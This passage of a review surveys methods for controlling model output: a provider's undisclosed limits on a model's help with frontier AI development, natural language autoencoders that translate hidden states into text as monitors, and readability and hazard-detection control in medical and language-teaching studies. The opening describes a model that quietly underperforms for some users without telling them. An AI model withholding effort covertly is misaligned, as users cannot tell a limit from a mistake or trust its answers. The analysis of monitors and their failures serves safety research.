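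Camargo offers no evidence that major providers secretly steer their models for political or commercial ends. However, in June 2026, Anthropic announced in the model card for Claude Fable 5 that it would limit the model's usefulness for developing frontier language models. The possible methods included changes to the prompt, steering vectors and small changes to the weights, and the limits would "not be visible to the user". Ready (2026), who trains small models for a travel app, quotes this passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* and objects to it. When Claude gives him poor advice about one of his models, he can't tell whether Claude made a mistake, the problem has no solution, or a hidden limit was active.

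According to Ready, Anthropic said the policy affected 0.03% of developers. Anthropic had also disclosed that the policy existed, unlike the covert steering in Camargo's examples. But users can't tell from a general notice whether a particular answer was limited, and fingerprints wouldn't help either. To address Ready's complaint, the provider would have to mark each response it had limited. That would also show the people it wants to hinder when the limits apply, which may be why Anthropic hid them.

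### How far hidden states can be translated into text

A readable mechanism would help most when the result doesn't match the request. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to break a model into understandable parts and fully explain how they produce its behaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team has shifted towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months. This is partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading the output. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

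Lindsey argues that it becomes more urgent to develop monitors that inspect hidden states directly as written reasoning becomes less informative. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), inspects hidden states by translating them into text. One language model describes a hidden state in up to about 500 tokens, and a second tries to rebuild the hidden state from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. The reconstructions scored 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average hidden state and 1 is perfect.

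The descriptions helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The prompts and answers alone did not reveal the cause. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples. They then found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not.

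Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the tool to steer. When Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and made matching edits. They then turned both versions back into hidden states and used the difference between them as a steering vector. This worked about half the time, which is some evidence that the description had picked up information the model was using.

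Individual statements are much less dependable. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64% of the claims Anthropic's Opus 4.6 tool made about a text's themes were plausible, compared with 28% of its claims about particular people or things and 24% of its claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur over several tokens and confirm them by other methods.

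The same article tests whether a good reconstruction guarantees a true description. Before the main training, these tools learn from another model's guesses about what a hidden state contains. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, the researchers replaced those guesses with deliberately false ones. The resulting tool scored 0.68 for reconstruction, close to the 0.70 of a tool trained on ordinary guesses, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. One likely reason is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the latest token correctly, which carries much of the information needed for reconstruction. Only 7.6% of the ordinary tool's statements were plausible, so these percentages may not apply to larger models. But the Opus tool had a lower reconstruction score, 0.61, and far more plausible statements, which also suggests that the score is not a reliable measure of truth.

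A simpler tool is less able to produce made-up details. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) present preliminary work on the J++ lens, which reads out concepts using one linear map per layer. In their tests, it recovered intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions of the lens.

All these tools need access to the hidden states, so a customer who receives only text can't use them to look for undisclosed steering. Natural language autoencoders are too slow to run on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. They describe what a hidden state contains at one layer and one token, but don't show how the model computes with it. For the teacher's story, a description of the hidden state just before the first sentence might mention simple language for children, but it wouldn't show how the model got from there to a particular word.

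## What has worked in medicine and education?

Text generation needs tighter control in medicine and education than in film reviews. A wrong sentence about chest pain in a leaflet is worse than a stiff one because it can stop a patient from getting help. Experts have to define many of the attributes, such as whether a message describes an emergency or whether a reply suits a first-year student of Japanese. Labelled examples are scarce because each one takes an expert's time. Reading level is the exception because a program can label any text with a formula, which probably explains why so much of the work on health text concerns it.

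### Training on a stated grade

In *MedReadCtrl*, Tran, Yao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to write at a requested US school grade. They used the usual method for readable attributes, in which a program measures the reading level of each example answer and the instruction asks for text "with a readability score around" that number. The reading level was the average of four formulas based on word and sentence length. The examples covered simplifying a text, paraphrasing it, and writing a sentence that follows from it.

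The table shows how far the text was from the requested grade on average, for requests from grade 1 to grade 12.

| Medical text | MedReadCtrl | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of medical jargon | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| Sentences based on health records | 2.88 | 3.57 |
| Transcribed medical reports | 1.74 | 1.91 |
| All three | 2.00 | 2.36 |

MedReadCtrl had trained on the first two kinds of text but not on the third. Without this training, the same Llama model wrote at nearly the same level whatever grade the instruction named, so the training clearly had an effect. MedReadCtrl's advantage over GPT-4 is only about a third of a grade, though, and both systems missed the target by two grades or more. GPT-4's errors were also largest at high grades, which matter less for patient leaflets.

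Two medical experts saw a larger difference when they compared the systems' outputs, in random order, on 30 medical texts at grades 2, 5, 8 and 11. They preferred MedReadCtrl 71.7% of the time and GPT-4 23.3%. The gap was widest at grade 2, where they gave MedReadCtrl 4.27 out of 5 and GPT-4 2.92 for how well the language suited the grade. GPT-4 shortened its sentences but kept words such as "phlegm", which readability formulas hardly penalise because it is short. Both experts are co-authors of the study, so an independent panel would be more convincing.

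### Measuring the text outside the model

A clinic that can't train a model can still measure the readability of text and use the result. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues (2026) collected 400 questions about eye conditions from YouTube comments and asked four models to answer each at the question's reading level. They sorted the questions and answers into three levels by Flesch Reading Ease score, where higher scores mean easier text.

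The table shows how well the level of the answer agreed with the level of the question for each of four prompts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A miss by two levels counts four times as much as a miss by one.

| What the prompt did | Gemini 3 | GPT 5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-OSS-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not mention reading level | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
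| Asked the model to judge the level from the wording | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Gave the formula and asked the model to apply it | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Stated the level that a program had calculated | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.88 |

The models were much better at writing to a given level than at measuring one. When they judged the question's level from its wording, their judgements barely agreed with the formula (−0.04 to 0.13). Yet their answers closely matched their own judgements, with agreement of 0.94 for Gemini and 0.82 for Claude. Even with the formula in the prompt, GPT 5.2's estimates of the score were wrong by 24 points on average and Gemini's by 8. Calculating the score with a few lines of code removes this source of error.

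Part of the agreement depends on which formula is used. When Bulla and colleagues measured both texts with the Dale–Chall formula, which counts unfamiliar words, Gemini's agreement fell from 0.94 to 0.58. The program's calculation still gave the best result for every model.

A harder problem is that the wording of a question may say little about how well its writer reads. The Flesch score is

$$206.835 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

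If someone types 99 simple words, averaging 1.3 syllables, without a full stop, the formula treats them as one sentence and gives a score of about −4, in the hardest level. With a full stop after every 11 words, the same message scores 86, in the easiest level. A worried patient who leaves out punctuation could receive the most difficult answer. Bulla and colleagues acknowledge that the score is less stable for irregular text and that they didn't assess anyone's health literacy. A clinic could avoid the problem by asking patients what kind of explanation they prefer.

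In *Unlocking the Ability of Generative Artificial Intelligence to Improve Health Communication*, Amin, Skaggs and colleagues (2026) selected explanations by their measured reading level rather than the grade requested in the prompt. They had ChatGPT explain 200 childhood conditions and symptoms, using 36 prompts for each, with three wordings for each of twelve school grades. A program then measured the reading level of the explanations, and the researchers kept one for each of four levels, from grades 5–6 to grades 11–12. They looked for text within a quarter of a grade of the middle of each range and took the longest if several qualified.

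The grades in the prompts poorly predicted the reading level of the explanations. When the prompt was written as if by a first grader who read at the first-grade level, the median explanation was at grade 10.5. No prompt produced a median below grade 6.6. After selection and expert editing, the medians for the four levels were 5.8, 7.5, 9.5 and 11.5, against targets of 5.5, 7.5, 9.5 and 11.5.

The 36 prompts produced texts at a wide range of levels. This helps because generating many texts and discarding those that miss the target takes a lot of compute when few succeed. The method also needs no access to the model's internals. The lowest level was the hardest to reach, and some texts meant for it were still above grade 6.

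The results also suggest that a prompt works better if it asks for basic words and short sentences as well as a grade level. Two of the three wordings did this for grades 1 to 5 only. With one of them, the median length rose from 114 words for a grade-5 request to 306 for a grade-6 request, and the reading level rose from 7.4 to 8.2. ChatGPT evidently responded more to the request for basic words and short sentences than to a difference of one grade.

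### Whether simpler text stayed correct

All three studies checked medical accuracy as well as reading level. In the MedReadCtrl study, the two experts gave MedReadCtrl's texts an average of 4.61 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 4.33 for GPT-4's. But MedReadCtrl's texts were least accurate for the readers least able to spot a mistake. Averaged over the three kinds of text, its accuracy score was 4.33 at grade 2 and 4.80 at grade 8.

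Some of the mistakes change the medical meaning. MedReadCtrl rewrote "increasing chest pain episodes" as "he gets hurt in his chest a lot", which turns a possible heart problem into an injury. Tran and colleagues report this example themselves and suggest checking the output against trusted medical sources.

Other examples they present as successes also lose or add information. GPT-4's grade-2 description of a spinal cord X-ray mentioned that a special dye goes into the space around the cord. MedReadCtrl wrote, "A special picture of the spine that helps doctors see inside." That is easier to read, but a patient preparing for the procedure would want to know about the dye. At grade 11, MedReadCtrl expanded a note about seeing the patient again in three months into a promise to assess the condition and decide whether to adjust the treatment. The clinician may intend that, but the note didn't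 say so. Asking for a higher grade level can therefore lead a model to invent content to fill longer sentences.

In the eye study, language models compared each answer with an ophthalmologist's reference answer. When the prompt stated the calculated level, accuracy fell from 100% to 99.75% for GPT 5.2, from 98.75% to 98.25% for Gemini and from 97% to 95.75% for Claude. These drops are small enough to be due to chance. The smaller GPT-OSS-20b fell from 90% to 85.5% with the same prompt and to 83.75% with the formula prompt. The drop with the formula prompt was statistically significant.

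Bulla and colleagues counted an answer as accurate even if it left out information, as long as the rest was correct. They graded completeness separately, from 1 to 3, and the average score fell for all four models, for example from 2.91 to 2.80 for GPT 5.2. Two clinicians checked 640 of the answers. The language models agreed with the senior ophthalmologist on accuracy in 89.5% of cases, while the two clinicians agreed with each other in 83.8%.

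Amin and colleagues used the strictest review procedure, in which three professors of medicine, all co-authors, checked the 800 selected explanations, corrected errors and added important missing information. Between 93.5% and 95.5% of the texts at each level needed no change. This is encouraging, but each text may have had only one reviewer. The easiest explanations were also much shorter than the hardest, with a median of 97 words compared with 357, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Reviewers may also accept omissions in a text for children that they would correct in one for parents.

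These studies support using current models to draft health text, with a program to measure it and a clinician to approve it. They don't show that patients understand the result better, because none of them asked patients or children to read the texts.

### Detecting hazards in clinical messages

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested control on a task where mistakes are more dangerous. They gave two models 400 short case descriptions and asked whether each described a clinical hazard that required action. A physician wrote 200 of the cases, 132 of which contained hazards. The other 200 were real messages from patients in Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, and only 12 of those contained hazards. Three physicians agreed on the correct label for each case.

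The models answered in ordinary sentences. A program counted a hazard as detected if the answer contained any phrase from a list, such as "call 911", "urgent care" or "call your doctor". By this measure, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 detected 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45%, and raised false alarms on 16% of the benign cases.

The researchers then trained a probe, a linear classifier applied to Qwen's hidden states, to separate hazards from benign cases. Its AUROC was 0.98, which means it scores a randomly chosen hazard above a randomly chosen benign case 98% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Basu and colleagues conclude that the model has nearly perfect knowledge of the hazards but fails to act on it, a gap they put at 53 percentage points.

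That figure is an AUROC of 98% minus a detection rate of 45%, which are different quantities. A probe with an AUROC of 0.98 doesn't necessarily detect 98% of hazards, because the detection rate depends on how many false alarms the user accepts.

The keyword scoring also understated Qwen's detection rate. The list included "contact your provider", for example, but not "contact the patient's healthcare provider". When the researchers used a broader list on the same answers, Qwen's rate rose from 45% to 73%. Even that may be too low, because 37 of the 132 hazards that the physician wrote concerned privacy or taking medicines as prescribed, and a good answer to those might contain no urgent phrase. The program can also overcount, since it would treat a routine closing line such as "call your doctor if this gets worse" as a detection.

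The probe, meanwhile, may have looked better than it was. Nearly all the hazards came from the physician, and most of the benign cases came from real patients. A probe that ignored danger and recognised only which source a text came from would have an AUROC of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{132}{144} + \frac{188}{256}\right) = 0.83$$

The actual probe did much better than that, so it must have used other information. But it already scored 0.96 at the model's first layer, where little processing has happened. This suggests that vocabulary and style were enough for most of the separation. Training and testing the probe on the physician's cases alone would show how well it recognises danger itself.

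### Trying to correct the missed hazards

Basu and colleagues next altered the models' hidden states to test whether this would correct the missed hazards without losing the correct detections. They used concept steering on Steerling-8B and several kinds of vector on Qwen. The Steerling results in the table cover only the hazards the physician wrote.

| Change to the model | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections broken |
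|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts suppressed | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts suppressed | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: sparse autoencoder features raised | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: vector at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: random vector, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen: random vector, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |
| Qwen: vector at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

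For Steerling, the researchers chose the 20 concepts whose scores differed most between detected and missed hazards of the same kind, then set those scores to fixed values between 0 and 1. The first row shows what they call the best result, from setting the scores to 0. It is counterintuitive that suppressing concepts linked to hazards would help a model notice them, and suppressing random concepts corrected more errors.

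The pattern looks like chance. With random concepts suppressed, the model detected 44 of the 132 hazards, or one third. If its new answers were unrelated to its old ones, we would expect it to correct about 28 of its 85 earlier misses (one third) and to miss about 31 of the 47 hazards it had detected before (two thirds). It actually corrected 26 and newly missed 29. The researchers had generated the original answers with random sampling, so running the unsteered model again might have changed just as many. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether steering had any effect.

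We can learn little from this experiment about what concept steering could do in a better setting. Basu and colleagues used the base version of Steerling-8B, which had not learned to follow instructions. Before steering, it detected 35% of hazards and raised false alarms on 30% of benign cases, so it could hardly tell the two apart. The chosen concepts also had average scores of only about 0.05, so setting them to 0 removed very little. Raising the scores to 1 did no better, but Madsen and colleagues amplify concepts differently, and even with their method about a third of concepts didn't respond in the base model.

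Madsen and colleagues derived Steerling's list of 33,732 concepts from document tags. The study describes these concepts as medical, but they include non-medical ones such as publishing. Some may well be medical, but nobody designed the list to cover drug interactions or obstetric emergencies.

Comparing the named concepts with random ones is still the right kind of test for whether the named concepts drive the output, and it showed no sign that they do. This is a reason for clinics to be cautious about correcting a model by adjusting concepts whose names sound relevant.

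The zeros for the sparse autoencoder are also hard to interpret. Basu and colleagues trained it on the hidden states of only 62,662 tokens, and on average 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active at once, which is far from sparse. No output changed, even with random features. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change, but replacing a hidden state with an imperfect reconstruction would normally alter a few words. The change may have been too weak, or the program may not have applied it as intended.

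The vector at layer 23, an ordinary difference of means between the hazards that Qwen detected and those it missed, gave the best result. At strength 10 it raised the number of detected hazards from 65 to 80, which was 56% of the total. The researchers ran out of computing time before they could test a random vector at that strength. At strength 5, the real vector had a net gain of 10 cases and a random one had a net loss of 6, so the direction probably matters.

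It is less clear how much this would help patients. The researchers built the vector from the same cases on which they tested it. They also reported results only for the hazards, so we don't know whether the vector caused false alarms among the benign cases. A vector that made every answer end with "call your doctor" would correct all the misses without causing new ones. About half of Qwen's apparent misses were counted as detections under the broader phrase list, so the vector may partly represent a preference for certain phrases. Better scoring added 28 percentage points to the detection rate without changing the model, while the best steering added 10.

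Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe to flag messages for a person to review. This use is more promising because the hidden states don't have to change the answer, and a false alarm takes a few minutes of a nurse's time. The probe would need testing on many more real messages before anyone relied on it, because 12 real hazards are too few to estimate how many it would miss.

### Conversation practice for beginners

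In *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning*, Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch (2025) tried to keep a chatbot's Japanese simple enough for first- and second-year students to follow. They used the five levels of the Japanese Language Proficiency Test, and could train a classifier because there was already a collection of Japanese web sentences labelled by difficulty.

Their main method adapts Yang and Klein's FUDGE. The classifier predicts the difficulty of a sentence from its beginning, and the program mixes its scores with those of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model for the 50 likeliest next tokens:

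$$\text{logits} = (1-\lambda)\,\text{logits}_{\text{model}} + \lambda\,\text{logits}_{\text{classifier}}$$

The researchers set λ to 0.8 for the study with students. Suppose the model gives a difficult word a logit of 3 and an easy one a logit of 1, which makes the difficult word about 7 times as likely. If the classifier gives them −1 and 1, the mixed logits are −0.2 and 1.0, and the easy word becomes about 3 times as likely as the difficult one.

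Jin and colleagues compared this method with two prompts and a selection method. The short prompt named the student's level, such as "absolute beginner". The detailed prompt described the level and added a sample conversation and 100 expressions the student knew. The selection method generated five replies and chose the one with the smallest share of words above the student's level. Six university students held a six-turn spoken conversation with each version, marked the words they didn't understand, and said whether they had understood each reply overall.

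| Control | Replies understood | Words not understood | Naturalness, 1–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 39.4% | 17.2% | 5.67 |
| Detailed prompt | 58.3% | 11.0% | 6.50 |
| Best of five replies | 58.3% | 12.1% | 7.50 |
| FUDGE | 83.3% | 8.0% | 7.33 |

The researchers emphasise the rise from 39.4% to 83.3%, but the detailed prompt is the fairer comparison because a teacher could easily write one. FUDGE beat it by 25 percentage points, or nine replies out of 36. With only six students, one or two people could account for much of that. Still, a plausible cause of the advantage is that the prompted chatbot's language became harder as the conversation went on, while FUDGE, which applies the classifier to every token, stayed at about the same difficulty.

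Shorter replies may explain part of the improvement. In 75 simulated conversations, the average reply had 76 tokens with FUDGE at this strength, 104 with the short prompt and 128 with the detailed prompt. The differences in difficulty were also much smaller in these conversations, with 15.7% of words above the target level for the short prompt, 14.4% for the detailed prompt and 13.3% for FUDGE. Raising λ to 0.9 lowered FUDGE's share to 11.9%, but higher values quickly made the language less fluent.

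Jin and colleagues propose the share of words that are too difficult as an automatic measure, because it had a correlation of 0.78 with whether students failed to understand a reply. However, they calculated that correlation from words the students had marked themselves. It shows that people tend not to understand replies containing many words they don't know. It doesn't show whether a program can predict this from vocabulary lists, which a teacher would need to know before using the measure.

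The study shows that a small classifier can help when a prompt isn't precise enough. But the researchers couldn't use FUDGE with GPT-4, because FUDGE needs the full output probabilities. They measured students' comprehension during the conversation, but not whether their Japanese improved.

### Feedback at a chosen level of thinking

Teachers also distinguish between kinds of thinking. Bloom's taxonomy, a widely used classification of learning goals, has six levels: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. Feedback on a student's program might include a reminder of a rule (remember) or a question about which of two solutions is better (evaluate). No formula can measure a comment's level, and a single comment can belong to several.

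In *Steered Generation via Gradient Descent on Sparse Features*, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2025) had too little real feedback to work with, so they had Claude write it. Claude produced programming exercises in C++, correct and faulty answers to them, and feedback at each of the six levels. The researchers then fine-tuned a small Phi-3 model on this material and steered it as follows:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder for each attention head in a middle layer, using the head's queries.
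2. Average the sparse features of the examples at each Bloom level. Each average is that level's prototype.
3. Let the model write feedback, and encode its queries as sparse features z.
4. Adjust z by gradient steps towards the requested level, turn it back into queries, and generate the feedback again.

The later version of the method measures closeness to level k by

$$p(k \mid z) = \frac{e^{-\lVert z - c_k \rVert^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert z - c_j \rVert^2}}$$

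where $c_k$ is the prototype of level k. The idea behind changing queries is that they affect what the model looks at without overwriting the rest of the hidden state.

This objective rewards distance from the other prototypes as well as closeness to the right one. Suppose there are only two levels, with prototypes at 0 and 2, and the target is 2. The target level's probability is 0.982 at 2 but 0.99999 at 4, which is as far from the target as the wrong prototype is. Stopping once the gradient becomes small limits the drift, but a large step can still overshoot. Bing and Shao's optimised concept codes failed after drifting much too far in a similar way.

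The sparse features separated the levels only moderately well. With 300 examples per level, the nearest prototype was correct 38% of the time at the sparsity setting used for steering, compared with 17% for guessing. The least sparse setting reached 43%, although Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas say that more sparsity generally improved the separation. In this first study, Claude both wrote the examples and classified the steered feedback.

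In *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026) added GPT-4o as a second judge and compared more methods. The table shows how often GPT-4o assigned the feedback to the requested level for their method and for a difference-of-means vector.

| Requested level | Sparse query features | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | 10.8% | 9.7% |
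| Understand | 28.9% | 21.5% |
| Apply | 8.4% | 1.6% |
| Analyse | 31.0% | 46.4% |
| Evaluate | 54.7% | 45.6% |
| Create | 18.4% | 8.3% |
| Average | 25.4% | 22.2% |

With Claude as the judge, the averages were 27.1% and 25.0%. The new method was the best of the seven tested but missed the requested level about three times out of four. Much of its success came from "evaluate", the kind of feedback the model tended to write anyway. Adding a penalty for moving too far from the original features made this bias worse. That version reached 80.2% for "evaluate" but no more than 5% for four of the other five levels.

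Sparsity itself may help. When the researchers applied the same gradient method directly to the queries, without the autoencoder, the average under GPT-4o was 21.1%. The sparse version also had a higher AxBench combined score on five of the six levels, though the difference was often slight, as with 0.950 against 0.907 for "understand".

The comparison of hit rates doesn't include simply prompting the model for the desired feedback. A teacher would need that result before choosing steering, because a capable model can be asked in one sentence for feedback that makes the student compare two solutions. The researchers chose Phi-3 partly because small models follow such requests poorly, so steering may be more useful when a school has to run a small model on its own computers.

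The judges in these experiments decided which Bloom level the feedback had and whether it engaged with the student's code, but nobody checked whether the feedback was correct. One exercise in the data asks for a function that swaps two numbers, and the faulty answer overwrites the first number before saving it. Feedback that describes this code as efficient could count as "evaluate" and as relevant without helping the student fix the error.
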